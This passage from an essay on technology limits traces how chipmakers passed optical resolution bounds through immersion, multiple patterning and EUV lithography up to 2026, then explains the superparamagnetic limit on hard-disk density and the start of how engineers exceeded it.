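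Immersion was difficult because the wafer moves at high speed under the lens, and the water has to stay uniform, at a constant temperature and free of bubbles. Drops left behind can stain the resist, and the flow can carry particles from the wafer's edge onto the chips. Lin and colleagues at TSMC found that soaking the wafer after exposure reduced defects in one test from 170 to 70. When they also changed the order in which the machine exposed the chips, a typical batch averaged 4.8 defects per wafer, but the machine processed about 15 percent fewer wafers.

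Even before they had solved these problems, immersion could produce more working chips than dry exposure. In a trial with memory chips, TSMC exposed one layer with water on some wafers and without it on others. The immersion wafer had 72 good chips and 70 bad ones, while the dry wafer had 62 good and 80 bad. Lin attributed the difference to depth of focus. At the same resolution, water increases the depth of focus by a factor greater than its refractive index, and in the trial that gain outweighed the extra defects.

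The Dutch equipment maker ASML dates its first immersion machine to 2003 and its first for volume production to 2006. In 2007 it shipped a machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35.

### The limit at 36 nanometres

With that aperture, the finest half-pitch a single exposure can print is

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

*ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) reports that the new machine had demonstrated a resolution of 36.5 nanometres, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.255, about 2 percent above the lower bound of 0.25.

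Engineers then tried to raise the aperture again with a liquid of higher refractive index. But the light has to pass through the lens before it reaches the liquid, and the glass in these lenses has an index of only about 1.56. Lin calculated that if the last surface of the lens is flat, no liquid can raise the aperture above about 1.48. Going further would have required either a curved surface, which causes other problems, or a new lens material with a higher index. Owa and Nagasaka report that by 2008 the materials were so far behind schedule that the scanner makers cancelled their plans. A decade later, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* still had an aperture of 1.35. This is a limit of the design, set by the water and the available glass, but so far nobody has exceeded it in production.

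The 36-nanometre bound applies to the spacing of lines, not their width. A factory can print a line and then etch it narrower, and chipmakers did this routinely with transistor gates. The 2003 roadmap had them printing gates 65 nanometres wide that year and etching them down to 45. Narrower gates make transistors faster, but etching them doesn't fit more lines onto the chip.

### Two exposures, or four

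Factories pack lines more closely by splitting the pattern between two masks. One mask prints every second line and the other prints the lines in between, so each exposure stays within the limit. With a pitch of 72 nanometres per exposure, a factory can make the lines 18 nanometres wide, which leaves gaps of 54 nanometres. Printing a second set of 18-nanometre lines in the middle of those gaps gives a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, compared with 36 for a single exposure.

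The factory can't simply expose the same resist twice. Suppose the first exposure delivers light in the proportion 1 + cos(2πx/p) at position x, and the second, shifted by half a pitch, delivers 1 − cos(2πx/p). The sum is 2 everywhere, so a resist that adds up the light it receives would record no pattern. The factory therefore usually etches the first pattern into the layer below before applying new resist for the second. Lin also mentions hardening the first resist chemically and coating another over it. He thought it would be better still to have a resist that responded sharply enough to need no intermediate step.

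Another method needs only one exposure for the dense lines. Manufacturers print lines at a pitch of 72 nanometres, narrow them to 18 and cover everything with a film 18 nanometres thick. They then etch straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves upright walls, called spacers, on both sides of each line. Removing the original lines leaves two walls for every printed line, again with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. If manufacturers narrow these walls and repeat the process with a thinner film, they get four walls per printed line and a half-pitch of 9 nanometres. Engineers call the two versions double and quadruple patterning. The thickness of the film determines the width of the walls, and manufacturers can control that thickness far more finely than they can focus light.

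Each exposure still obeys the bound of 0.25, and the extra density comes from etching and deposition, which the resolution formula doesn't cover. Concluding from the formula that chips would stop at a half-pitch of 36 nanometres also meant assuming one exposure per layer. The roadmaps show people beginning to question this assumption. The 2003 edition said a half-pitch of 32 nanometres was beyond optical lithography. The 2005 edition said 193-nanometre light would probably not reach it without better liquids, lens materials and resists, but that factories might get there by splitting the pattern between two or more masks, provided this was cheaper than the alternatives.

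According to Lin, splitting a layer between two masks doubles the number of processing steps, tools and masks needed. He expected the exposure machines to lose at least 40 percent of their throughput unless they were redesigned for the purpose. Some patterns can't be split between only two masks. If three contact holes all lie at the minimum distance from one another, each needs its own mask.

Alignment also becomes harder. When a layer takes one exposure, a misplaced mask shifts the whole layer relative to the one below but doesn't change the spacing between its lines. With two exposures, the error changes the spacing between neighbouring lines. ASML's 2007 machine had an alignment error of 4.6 nanometres, which at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres narrows one gap to 13.4 and widens the next to 22.6. Raaijmakers (2021) reports that ASML had reduced the error to 1 nanometre by 2021, which would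 make the gaps 17 and 19.

Spacers avoid most of this problem because both walls come from the same printed line. However, if that line is too wide or too narrow, the gaps are unequal. A line 20 nanometres wide instead of 18 leaves alternating gaps of 20 and 16 nanometres. The film also wraps around the end of each line, so the walls form closed loops that the factory has to cut with at least one more mask. The method suits memory chips, which consist largely of parallel lines. Logic designers have had to draw their densest layers as straight parallel lines with cuts.

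Chipmakers accepted these costs for longer than most people expected. *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, an abstract by Flagello, a researcher at the scanner maker Nikon, describes factories using immersion machines in volume production to print features of about 10 nanometres, a twentieth of the wavelength. His claim that "nobody predicted this" is a little too strong, since the 2005 roadmap had named the method and Lin calculated in 2006 that splitting the pattern could bring the half-pitch down to 19 nanometres. But Lin doubted that it would be economical and thought that EUV or electron beams might take over.

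In 2018 ASML began shipping an immersion machine for the chip generations called 7 and 5 nanometres (Shilov, 2018, *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*). These names are not measurements of the half-pitch. The "45-nanometre" generation of logic chips, for example, had a half-pitch of 65 nanometres, by Lin's figures. ASML now sells a successor, the *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*, for critical layers of advanced memory and logic chips.

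## Extreme ultraviolet light and the move to a shorter wavelength

Multiple patterning let chipmakers keep their 193-nanometre lasers but required extra masks and steps. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long, and can print in one exposure what would otherwise take several. The first consumer product with an EUV-made chip went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at ASML, had once promised volume production in 2006, as Hofman recounts in *Making EUV* (2022).

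The move to EUV improves resolution by much less than it shortens the wavelength. The finest printable line depends on λ/NA, and the first generation of EUV scanners has a numerical aperture of 0.33, compared with 1.35 for an immersion machine. λ/NA therefore falls from 143 nanometres to 41, a factor of 3.5, while the wavelength falls by a factor of 14. With k1 at its lower bound of 0.25, the smallest half-pitch is about 10 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives the practical resolution of a single exposure as 13 nanometres, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.32.

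### How an EUV scanner works

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so engineers had to put the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern of absorbing material on its surface.

A polished metal surface reflects almost none of the EUV light that strikes it head-on. EUV mirrors instead consist of many thin layers of two alternating materials, based on molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little light. If every layer is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, or 3.4 nanometres, the reflections leave in step and reinforce one another. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the optics society's profile of the technology's founder, gives a reflectivity of 70 percent. The mirror absorbs the rest, so after eleven reflections the share of the light that remains is

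0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

SPIE counts a dozen reflections, which leave 1.4 percent of the light. Each additional mirror removes 30 percent of the remaining light, so designers cannot add mirrors to sharpen the image as freely as lens-makers add pieces of glass.

*Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018) describes how a first laser pulse strikes a droplet of liquid tin, a few tens of micrometres across, and flattens it into a disc. A second pulse turns the disc into a plasma, a gas of electrons and charged atoms, and the highly charged tin atoms emit extreme ultraviolet light that peaks at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The disc has to be angled correctly, because a tilted one can reflect the second pulse back into the laser.

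The first pulse spreads the tin droplet into a disc. According to *Controlling ion kinetic energy distributions in laser produced plasma sources* (2018), a carbon dioxide laser heats a plasma effectively only near a density of about 10¹⁹ per cubic centimetre, and an intact droplet is far denser than that. Using the disc, researchers have converted 4.7 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light.

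The source repeats this 50,000 times a second. Production requires about 250 watts of EUV light, so each droplet has to yield 5 millijoules. At 4.7 percent efficiency, that takes about a tenth of a joule of laser light per droplet, or more than 5 kilowatts in total.

Researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometres before they settled on 13.5. Hofman attributes the choice to tin, which emits strongly at that wavelength, and SPIE attributes it to the mirrors, which reflect best there. A scanner needs both, because it cannot use light that the mirrors absorb.

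### From the first image to the first product

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, was looking for a way to focus X-rays for lithography when he read a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee on the first multilayer mirrors for wavelengths of 10 to 100 nanometres. Such mirrors can focus and shrink an image. Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986, to an audience he remembered as highly sceptical.

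Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got a similar reception for his own proposal and vowed never to talk about the subject again. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs phoned him, then persuaded the US Department of Energy to pay for research. People still called the technology soft X-ray lithography. Around 1993 a manager at Bell Labs suggested "extreme ultraviolet", which sounded more like the deep-ultraviolet lithography the industry already had.

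By then, 193-nanometre lasers seemed to be as far as deep-ultraviolet light could go. SPIE recounts that Intel's research director, John Carruthers, concluded that the company's only viable option was a billion-dollar bet on an industry-wide EUV project. Andy Grove, one of his bosses, pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore saw no alternative, and Grove gave in.

In September 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola launched the EUV LLC, a consortium that paid three US national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) gives the budget as $250 million over three years. ASML joined in June 1999, though it was also working on an electron-beam technology, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999). The consortium completed its first full-scale prototype in April 2001.

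ASML expected the optics to be the hardest part, but after its German partner Zeiss solved that problem, the hardest part was the light source. The EUV LLC had compared six candidate sources and initially ranked the laser-driven tin plasma last. It later became the first choice, but its output stayed at a few watts for several years. ASML shipped prototype scanners to research centres in Belgium and New York in 2006 and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. Danny Brown, who led the work on the source, recalls in Wolff Zatezalo's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (2021) that the first installed prototype had a hundredth of the intended power.

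In 2013 the Californian company Cymer raised output past 10 watts by adding the pulse that flattens the droplet, and ASML bought Cymer the same year. Output later stalled at 80 watts. The engineers spent about a year returning to the basics to find which parts of the process they could scale up. A change to a module in the laser brought the power to 160 watts, and a new arrangement of the two pulses raised it above 200. The last step, to 250 watts, took six months of small adjustments, which Wolff Zatezalo describes as the most frustrating period.

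At 250 watts, a scanner could process 125 wafers an hour. If throughput rises in proportion to power, a 10-watt source would have allowed only five, not much better than the electron-beam machines that disappointed chipmakers in the 1980s. So EUV was still far too slow to use when Pease called its pursuit irrational in 2005.

Masks were another obstacle. A tiny bump beneath a mask's multilayer mirror coating distorts all the layers above it, and nobody can reach the bump without damaging them. *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015), a general survey, still reported that nobody could supply defect-free masks and that the industry lacked good ways to find or repair the defects. Masks must have improved enough soon afterwards, because Samsung adopted EUV for its 7-nanometre process in 2018, according to DIGITIMES. Its Galaxy Note10 phones, released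 in 2019, were the first commercial products with EUV-made chips.

### Promised dates and real ones

The people developing EUV underestimated how long it would take, and some were wrong by more than a decade. Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001) predicted processors made with EUV within five years. Doering gave the National Academies a more cautious forecast the same year. The table also includes ASML's forecast for High-NA EUV, the next generation of EUV machines.

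| Source of the forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1997 | EUV in factories early in the 2000s | 2018–2019 |
| Intel, 2001 | EUV-made processors in 2005–2006 | 2019 |
| Doering, National Academies, 2001 | A commercial machine by 2008 or earlier | Pre-production machine in 2010, production machine in 2013 |
| Benschop, quoted by Hofman | Volume production in 2006 | 2019 |
| Hofman, 2022 | High-NA EUV in volume production in 2025 | July 2026, for some layers of one product |

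Doering's forecast for the first generation of EUV came closest because he predicted a machine, while the others predicted its use in production. He was also optimistic about chip scaling only if the machines were cost-effective, and meeting that condition caused most of the delay. Benschop told Hofman that the basics of the machine were in place in 2010 but it was not productive enough to be affordable. Chipmakers then needed another generation or two of chips to adapt their masks, resists and design software.

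Intel's 2001 announcement also predicted that existing lithography would reach its physical limits within a few years, at a line width of about 0.1 micrometres. Existing lithography lasted longer than Intel expected, and EUV took longer to arrive. If Intel had been wrong only about EUV, chips would have stopped shrinking for over a decade. Immersion and multiple patterning let manufacturers keep shrinking them while they waited for EUV. As a result, by 2019 EUV had to compete with multiple patterning on 193-nanometre machines.

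### High-NA EUV

High-NA EUV raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. At the same k1, this makes lines 40 percent finer. Tom's Hardware gives a single-exposure resolution of 8 nanometres, down from 13. A factory can therefore use one exposure for some patterns that need two or three on an ordinary EUV scanner.

The larger aperture causes a problem at the mask. Because the mask is a mirror, light must strike it at a slant so that the incoming and outgoing beams stay apart. Each beam is a cone, and its width at the mask is the numerical aperture divided by the factor by which the optics shrink the pattern. Ordinary EUV scanners shrink it by a factor of four, which gives 0.33/4, or 0.08. With an aperture of 0.55, the same reduction would give 0.14, and the cones would overlap. ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern by a factor of eight in one direction, which lowers the figure to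 0.07, and by a factor of four in the other.

With a mask of the same size, the image on the wafer is then only half as long. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) gives the field as 26 × 16.5 millimetres, compared with 26 × 33 for an ordinary EUV scanner. That limits a chip printed in one exposure to 429 square millimetres. A factory has to print a larger chip in two halves and stitch them together, which loses some of the simplicity that finer resolution was supposed to bring.

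*Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025) describes a numerical aperture of 0.55 as the best balance of resolution, light transmission and field size, and reports that designs with the larger aperture of 0.60 transmit little light.

Larger masks would restore the full field. In September 2026 ASML and TSMC started an industry initiative to replace 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. ASML (2026) gives 2031 as the target for a pilot line and 2033 for production.

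Intel finished installing the first commercial High-NA scanner in 2024. In July 2026 it became the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with one, as ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses the machines for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, and the share of working chips matches that from ordinary EUV.

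Intel had designed this manufacturing process, called 18A, for ordinary EUV, and it approved the layers in question for both kinds of machine. Cutress thinks Intel wanted to gain experience with High-NA before its 14A process, planned for 2028, which will need it more. So the product is good evidence that the new machines are reliable enough for production, but Intel has not yet sold a chip that the older machines could not have made.

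Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA EUV by 8 September, according to ASML (2026). Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, puts this at about three-quarters of all wafers ever exposed on High-NA machines. Intel's million includes wafers used for machine tests and research, so fewer became products, perhaps far fewer.

The machines are still out of service more often than factories want. In February, Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* reported uptime of roughly 80 percent. By July it had reached 84 percent, and ASML was aiming for 90 percent in the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Ten machines were then running at four customers, and the latest model had processed 135 wafers an hour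 in acceptance tests.

TSMC held back from High-NA EUV for years because it considered ordinary EUV more cost-effective, even where a layer needed two exposures. Earlier in 2026 it still had no plans to use High-NA for the processes it will introduce in 2029. In September it committed to using the machines in volume production from 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls this a major shift. Samsung plans to use High-NA sooner, for memory chips by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and TrendForce cites a report that rival memory maker SK hynix has the same target.

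Intel and TSMC had the opposite roles in the previous transition, more than a decade ago, when Intel stayed with deep-ultraviolet light and TSMC saw EUV as a chance to take the lead. Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* describes Intel's choice as a mistake that lost it customers, which may help explain why Intel moved first this time.

### What limits resolution now

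*Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) showed that light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres can print finer lines than any scanner now does. The lines were printed using interference between crossed beams instead of the image of a mask. A factory also has to print billions of features quickly and without errors.

One difficulty is that EUV exposures contain few photons. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) points out that each photon carries 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193-nanometre light, so the same energy arrives in a fourteenth as many photons. Photons land at random, and their number varies by the same square-root rule as the number of impurity atoms in Wallmark and Marcus's transistors. If a small patch of resist absorbs 1,400 photons of 193-nanometre light on average, the count typically varies by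 37, or less than 3 percent. For the same energy of EUV light, the average is 100 photons and the count typically varies by 10, or 10 percent.

This makes the edges of lines ragged, an effect called line-edge roughness. It also causes rare, random failures in which a feature is missing from a pattern. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) calls these stochastic printing failures.

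Even very rare failures matter because a chip has so many features. Suppose that each contact hole absorbs 100 photons on average and fails to open if it absorbs 50 or fewer. Each hole then has about a 2.4 in a hundred million chance of failing, so a chip with a billion holes would have about 24 closed ones. With a resist half as sensitive and twice the dose, the average is 200 photons and the threshold is 100. The chance of failure falls to about four in a million billion, and practically every chip would have no closed holes.

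Manufacturers can therefore reduce the errors by using more light, but the scanner then spends longer on each field and processes fewer wafers an hour. Shrinking the half-pitch from 13 nanometres to 8 reduces a feature's area by a factor of 2.6, so the dose has to rise by the same factor to keep the number of photons per feature constant. The randomness is unavoidable, but the feature size at which it ruins chips depends on the resist and on how much light the manufacturer is willing to use.

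The resist adds randomness of its own because its ingredients are scattered unevenly through the film. Some chemists are trying to reduce this with polymers in which every unit has a fixed place in the chain. They also face a trade-off familiar from deep-ultraviolet resists, in which improving resolution, edge roughness or sensitivity tended to make one of the others worse. It is not obvious that this trade-off works the same way with EUV.

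EUV also blurs the pattern inside the resist. A photon of 193-nanometre light triggers the chemical change directly, but an EUV photon first knocks an electron out of an atom. That electron frees other, slower electrons, which can change the resist some distance from where the photon landed. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) treats this blur and line-edge roughness as the fundamental constraints on making transistors smaller. It proposes calculating how much light a material absorbs and how energetic its electrons are, so that chemists can look for resists that blur less.

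Depth of focus is a further constraint because it falls with the square of the numerical aperture. With the constant k2 set to 1, as in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, it is 124 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 and 45 nanometres at 0.55. The thickness of the resist uses up part of that distance. A thinner resist leaves more room for focusing errors but absorbs fewer photons, which makes the random errors worse. The same paper recommends a lower aperture and more widely spaced lines for now. A projector with only two mirrors would deliver more photons to the wafer, and multiple patterning could produce the finer lines.

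## Why magnetic grains that are too small lose their data

Forecasters of hard disk limits measured progress by areal density, the number of bits stored per unit area. IBM's first disk drive, shipped in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch (Kryder, *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology*). By 2001, products held about 25 gigabits per square inch (Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues, 2001, *Advanced magnetic recording media for high-density data storage*), about twelve million times as many. By then, many researchers expected heat to start erasing data at around 40 gigabits per square inch.

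### Why a bit needs many grains

A disk drive stores data in a thin magnetic film made of tiny grains of a cobalt alloy. Each grain is a permanent magnet that can point in either of two directions. As the disk spins, the write head, a tiny electromagnet, magnetises one stretch of grains after another. A reversal of direction between two stretches stands for a 1, and no reversal stands for a 0. In the drives of the time, the grains pointed along the track, in the plane of the disk. Engineers call this longitudinal recording.

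Bertram (2005), in *intro to mag recording*, works out the size of a bit on a disk with 42 gigabits per square inch. Each bit is 51 nanometres long, and the head writes a strip 200 nanometres wide. The grains averaged 8.5 nanometres across in a film that IBM used for a 35-gigabit demonstration. With grains of that size, Bertram's bit would contain roughly 140 grains, six along its length and about 24 across its width.

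The grains lie at random positions, so the boundary between two bits follows their outlines and is ragged. *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, a 2000 review by Thompson and Best of IBM, explains that most of the noise comes from the grains at these boundaries. Robert M. White of Carnegie Mellon University derives how many grains a bit needs. The signals from N grains add up, so signal power grows as N². The random contributions partly cancel, so noise power grows only as N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to N, or about 10 log₁₀(N) in decibels (*Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients*, 2017), which gives 20 decibels for 100 grains and 10 for ten.

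If a manufacturer quadrupled the density without changing the grains, each bit would have a quarter as many grains, and the signal-to-noise ratio would fall to a quarter. So the grains have to shrink too. The film also has to get thinner to allow a sharper boundary between bits. Quadrupling the density therefore halves all three dimensions of a grain, which reduces its volume to an eighth.

### How heat reverses a grain

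A grain's magnetisation prefers to lie along one axis. If it makes an angle θ with that axis, the grain's energy is

E = Ku × V × sin²θ

where V is the grain's volume and Ku is a constant of the material, called its anisotropy. The energy is zero at 0 and 180 degrees, which are the two directions that store data. To get from one to the other, the magnetisation has to pass through 90 degrees, where the energy is KuV. This is the energy barrier that protects the data.

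Heat constantly jostles the magnetisation. The energy available from heat is about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Each jolt has a probability of roughly exp(−KuV/kT) of carrying the magnetisation over the barrier. If the jolts come about once every t0, the expected lifetime of the grain's direction is

t = t0 × exp(KuV/kT)

Louis Néel published this theory in 1949, before the first disk drive, and used it to explain how rocks keep a record of the Earth's magnetic field. William Fuller Brown derived it more rigorously in 1963. *Thermal Fluctuations of Magnetic Nanoparticles* (Coffey and Kalmykov, 2012) reviews the fifty years of work that followed.

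With t0 at one nanosecond, a lifetime of ten years requires KuV/kT to be about 40. For a material with a Ku of 2 × 10⁵ joules per cubic metre at 300 kelvin, the volume is then

V = 40 × kT / Ku ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻²⁵ m³

which is a cube about 9 nanometres wide. Halving the width cuts the ratio from 40 to 5 and the lifetime from ten years to about 150 nanoseconds. The table gives lifetimes for other cubes of the same material.

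| Width of grain | KuV/kT | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 48 | 30,000 years |
| 9 nm | 35 | 22 days |
| 8 nm | 25 | 55 seconds |
| 7 nm | 17 | 16 milliseconds |
| 6 nm | 10 | 34 microseconds |

A large collection of grains this unstable behaves like a paramagnet, a material that is magnetic only while a field acts on it, except that its elementary magnets are unusually strong. The density at which grains become so small that heat erases the data is therefore called the superparamagnetic limit.

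In practice a ratio of 40 is too low. Grains vary in size, and the smallest fail first. If the average grain has a ratio of 40, one that is equally tall but 20 percent narrower has a ratio of 26 and lasts about two minutes. *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2012) puts the practical minimum at 60, partly to allow for magnetic fields that oppose a grain's magnetization. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) applies the same minimum at 340 kelvin, the temperature in a working drive. At that ratio and temperature, the cube has to be about 11 nanometres wide.

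Experiments confirmed the effect. Weller and Moser (1999), also at IBM, found that recorded data began to decay at ratios of about 35. They estimated that a disk with 40 gigabits per square inch would need a ratio of about 60 to keep its data for ten years, depending on how much the grains varied in size. Fullerton and colleagues measured films of different thicknesses with grains of equal diameter and extrapolated the decay to ten years. The thickest film was very stable, but reducing the thickness by less than 50 percent pushed the projected signal loss past the 10 to 20 percent that drive designers usually accept.

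### From a grain size to a density

The lifetime formula gives the smallest stable grain of a given material. To convert that into an areal density, a forecaster also has to assume how many grains a bit needs. If a bit needs 200 grains, each 10 nanometres square, it takes up 20,000 square nanometres, which allows about 32 gigabits per square inch. With 100 grains per bit the limit doubles to about 65 gigabits, and with one it would be more than 6 terabits. Simonds (1995), in *Magnetoelectronics Today and Tomorrow*, described the ultimate limit as an ordered array of single particles, each about 8 nanometres square. If each particle held a bit, the density would be about 10 terabits per square inch, but nobody could make such an array at the time.

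The forecaster also has to assume a value for Ku. A higher Ku keeps smaller grains stable but makes the material harder to write on. The field that reverses a grain is 2Ku divided by the material's magnetisation, so doubling Ku doubles the field the write head has to supply. Conventional heads use iron-cobalt alloys, and Richter and colleagues put the maximum magnetisation of these alloys at 2.35 tesla.

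Designers therefore need small grains for a clear signal, a high Ku to keep those grains stable, and a Ku low enough for the head to write to them. Engineers call this conflict the trilemma of magnetic recording. The lifetime formula describes a natural limit, but the maximum areal density that researchers derived from it applied only to a particular design, because it also depended on the head, the film and the number of grains per bit.

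### The earlier ceilings

Long before thermal decay became a problem, people expected magnetic recording to reach its limits or lose to a rival. Speliotis, in *Data Storage*, recalls that by the mid-1960s computer designers believed memories addressed by laser beams would soon replace magnetic recording. Basic work on it stopped because nobody wanted to fund a technology that seemed about to die. The laser memories failed, partly because of problems with steering the beam and with the storage materials. Speliotis's own first job in industry was to develop metal-film tape because the iron oxide in ordinary tape was supposedly near its end. Metal film did not replace iron oxide in the next 25 years, and iron oxide was still widely used when Speliotis wrote in the early 1990s.

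Thompson and Best cite three published predictions of the maximum density: 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch. The people who predicted 2 and 7 megabits expected serious difficulties within five years and almost no further progress after ten. By 2000 the best drives had reached nearly a hundred times the highest predicted limit. Thompson and Best call these predictions "dismal failures" and attribute all of them to perceived engineering limits, meaning fixed assumptions about what engineers would be able to build.

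Thompson and Best thought the thermal limit was more fundamental, and the formula supports that view. Better manufacturing can make grains more uniform, but heat can still reverse a perfectly made grain if it is too small.

The forecast also depended very little on values that nobody knew exactly. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* puts t0 between a thousandth of a nanosecond and one nanosecond. At the lower end, a ten-year lifetime requires a ratio of 47 instead of 40, which makes the smallest stable grain only about 5 percent wider.

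Users could not reduce the minimum grain size much either by accepting disks that kept data for less time. Keeping data for one year instead of ten would allow grains only about 2 percent narrower. In optical lithography, by contrast, chipmakers had tripled the usable aperture by accepting a shallower depth of focus.

### Forecasts based on thermal decay

Lu and Charap (1994), in *Thermal instability at 10 Gbit/in(2) magnetic recording*, simulated up to six months of decay in recorded bits, using the grain size and anisotropy they expected disks to have at that density. The next year Simonds, who had just stepped down as head of an American storage industry consortium, thought 10 gigabits per square inch was feasible with longitudinal recording. He expected thermal decay to make another tenfold increase difficult, and suggested that grains magnetised at right angles to the disk might avoid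 the problem. He calculated that disks would reach 10 gigabits per square inch by 2005 at the growth rate of the time, but they reached it about five years earlier.

The best-known figure comes from *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* (1997), in which Charap, Lu and He simulated how the magnetisation of a film moves and decays. They projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch, which later writers often rounded to 40. They stated much of what they held fixed: longitudinal recording, a thin-film disk, a required signal-to-noise ratio, and a limit set by the heads then available on how strongly the film could resist reversal. They also assumed that heads would be able to write and read such small bits, which made the estimate generous in that respect.

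In the same journal issue, White, Newt and Pease (1997) warned in *Patterned media* that the limit might soon hinder progress. They examined disks patterned in advance but saw no clear way to build a working system. Kryder recalled ten years later that 36 gigabits had been widely seen as a fundamental limit.

Thompson and Best got a similar result for what they called simple scaling, in which every dimension shrinks in proportion and the materials stay the same. They expected an abrupt loss of stability at about 40 gigabits. But they pointed out that the industry had never followed simple scaling strictly, and listed three ways to depart from it further.

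The materials could store perhaps another two to four times as much energy in each grain before the write head became the limit. Bits could also be less elongated. At the time, drives packed about 16 times as many bits into an inch of track as tracks into an inch of radius. Reducing that ratio to 4 would shorten the noisy boundaries across the track and allow grains of about twice the diameter for the same noise. Finally, better error-correcting codes could double the density by recovering data from a weaker signal, though they would require more complex electronics and make small records take up more space.

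With these changes, Thompson and Best put the limit at 100 to 200 gigabits. They still assumed longitudinal recording and many grains per bit, and discussed alternatives to both separately. They predicted trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten, but expected progress to slow rather than stop.

Some researchers were already much more optimistic. *The Feasibility of Magnetic Recording at 1 Terabit per Square Inch* (2000) accepted that thermal stability sets a minimum grain size. Its example system approached one terabit with perpendicular recording, in which the grains are magnetized into or out of the disk, and signal processing that could read a bit from very few grains. Nobody had built such a system, but the calculation used the same physics as the 36-gigabit forecast and reached a density almost thirty times higher.

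### What the industry expected in 2001

By 2001, estimates of the limit varied widely. Fullerton and colleagues gave the range of predictions as 36 to 100 gigabits per square inch. *The Future of Magnetic Recording* predicted that growth would slow soon and that conventional recording would eventually reach several hundred gigabits. *Storage flies on Pixie Dust technology*, a trade report on a new disk coating from IBM, reported that the industry had once believed it could not get past 20 to 40 gigabits.

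In a July column for the trade publication eWeek, *Why I Welcome Superparamagnetism*, Baltazar (2001) reported industry talk that growth in disk capacity was about to come to a "screeching halt" at 150 gigabits. Baltazar welcomed the prospect because companies that could no longer solve every storage problem by buying bigger disks would have to manage their data properly.

All but the highest of these limits seemed close because density was more than doubling every year. Even at one doubling a year, disks would go from the 25 gigabits per square inch of 2001 products to 40 in about eight months and to 150 in just over two and a half years. White wrote in March that laboratories had already demonstrated slightly more than 50 gigabits, which he took as a sign that the effect might be less limiting than people had feared. He thought that one terabit should be achievable.

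## How hard disks passed the predicted density limit

The densest hard disk on sale in 2025 held about 2,130 gigabits per square inch, according to an IBM survey by Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) in *Data Storage Trends*. That is more than fifty times the limit of 36 to 40 gigabits that researchers in the late 1990s expected heat to impose. Heat still erases data stored in grains that are too small, as the lifetime formula predicts, but engineers got past the expected limit by changing the disk and the head.

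Over 25 years, engineers found ways to ease each of three conflicting requirements: small grains, an anisotropy (Ku) high enough to keep them stable, and a head field strong enough to write on them.

### Two layers that partly cancel

A thinner film gives sharper bits because it has less magnetism per unit area, but its shorter grains lose their data sooner. In 2001 IBM avoided this tradeoff with antiferromagnetically coupled media, which have two magnetic layers separated by a layer of ruthenium three atoms thick. At that thickness, the ruthenium causes the two layers to be magnetized in opposite directions.

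The write head's field magnetizes both layers in the same direction. When the field is removed, the thinner lower layer's magnetization reverses and cancels part of the upper layer's, so the read head detects only the difference. If the lower layer is a quarter as strong as the upper one, the disk behaves like a film three-quarters as thick as the upper layer, but the upper layer's grains keep their full height. Fullerton and colleagues at IBM found that such films lost less signal to heat than single-layer films with the same effective magnetic thickness.

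Manufacturers could keep using their existing heads and electronics because the signals from the two magnetic layers merge into a single pulse. The hard part was coating a whole disk evenly with ruthenium only three atoms thick. Wherever the coating has a gap, the two layers are magnetized in the same direction instead of in opposite directions.

Fullerton and colleagues expected the technique to take longitudinal recording to 100 gigabits per square inch, almost three times the best-known forecast of the limit. The grains would still lie in the plane of the disk, and the head would be conventional.

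### Perpendicular recording

In perpendicular recording, the grains point into or out of the disk instead of along the track. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University in Japan proposed its modern form in the 1970s, though people had experimented with it since the earliest years of magnetic recording. Perpendicular recording allows a stronger write field and taller grains.

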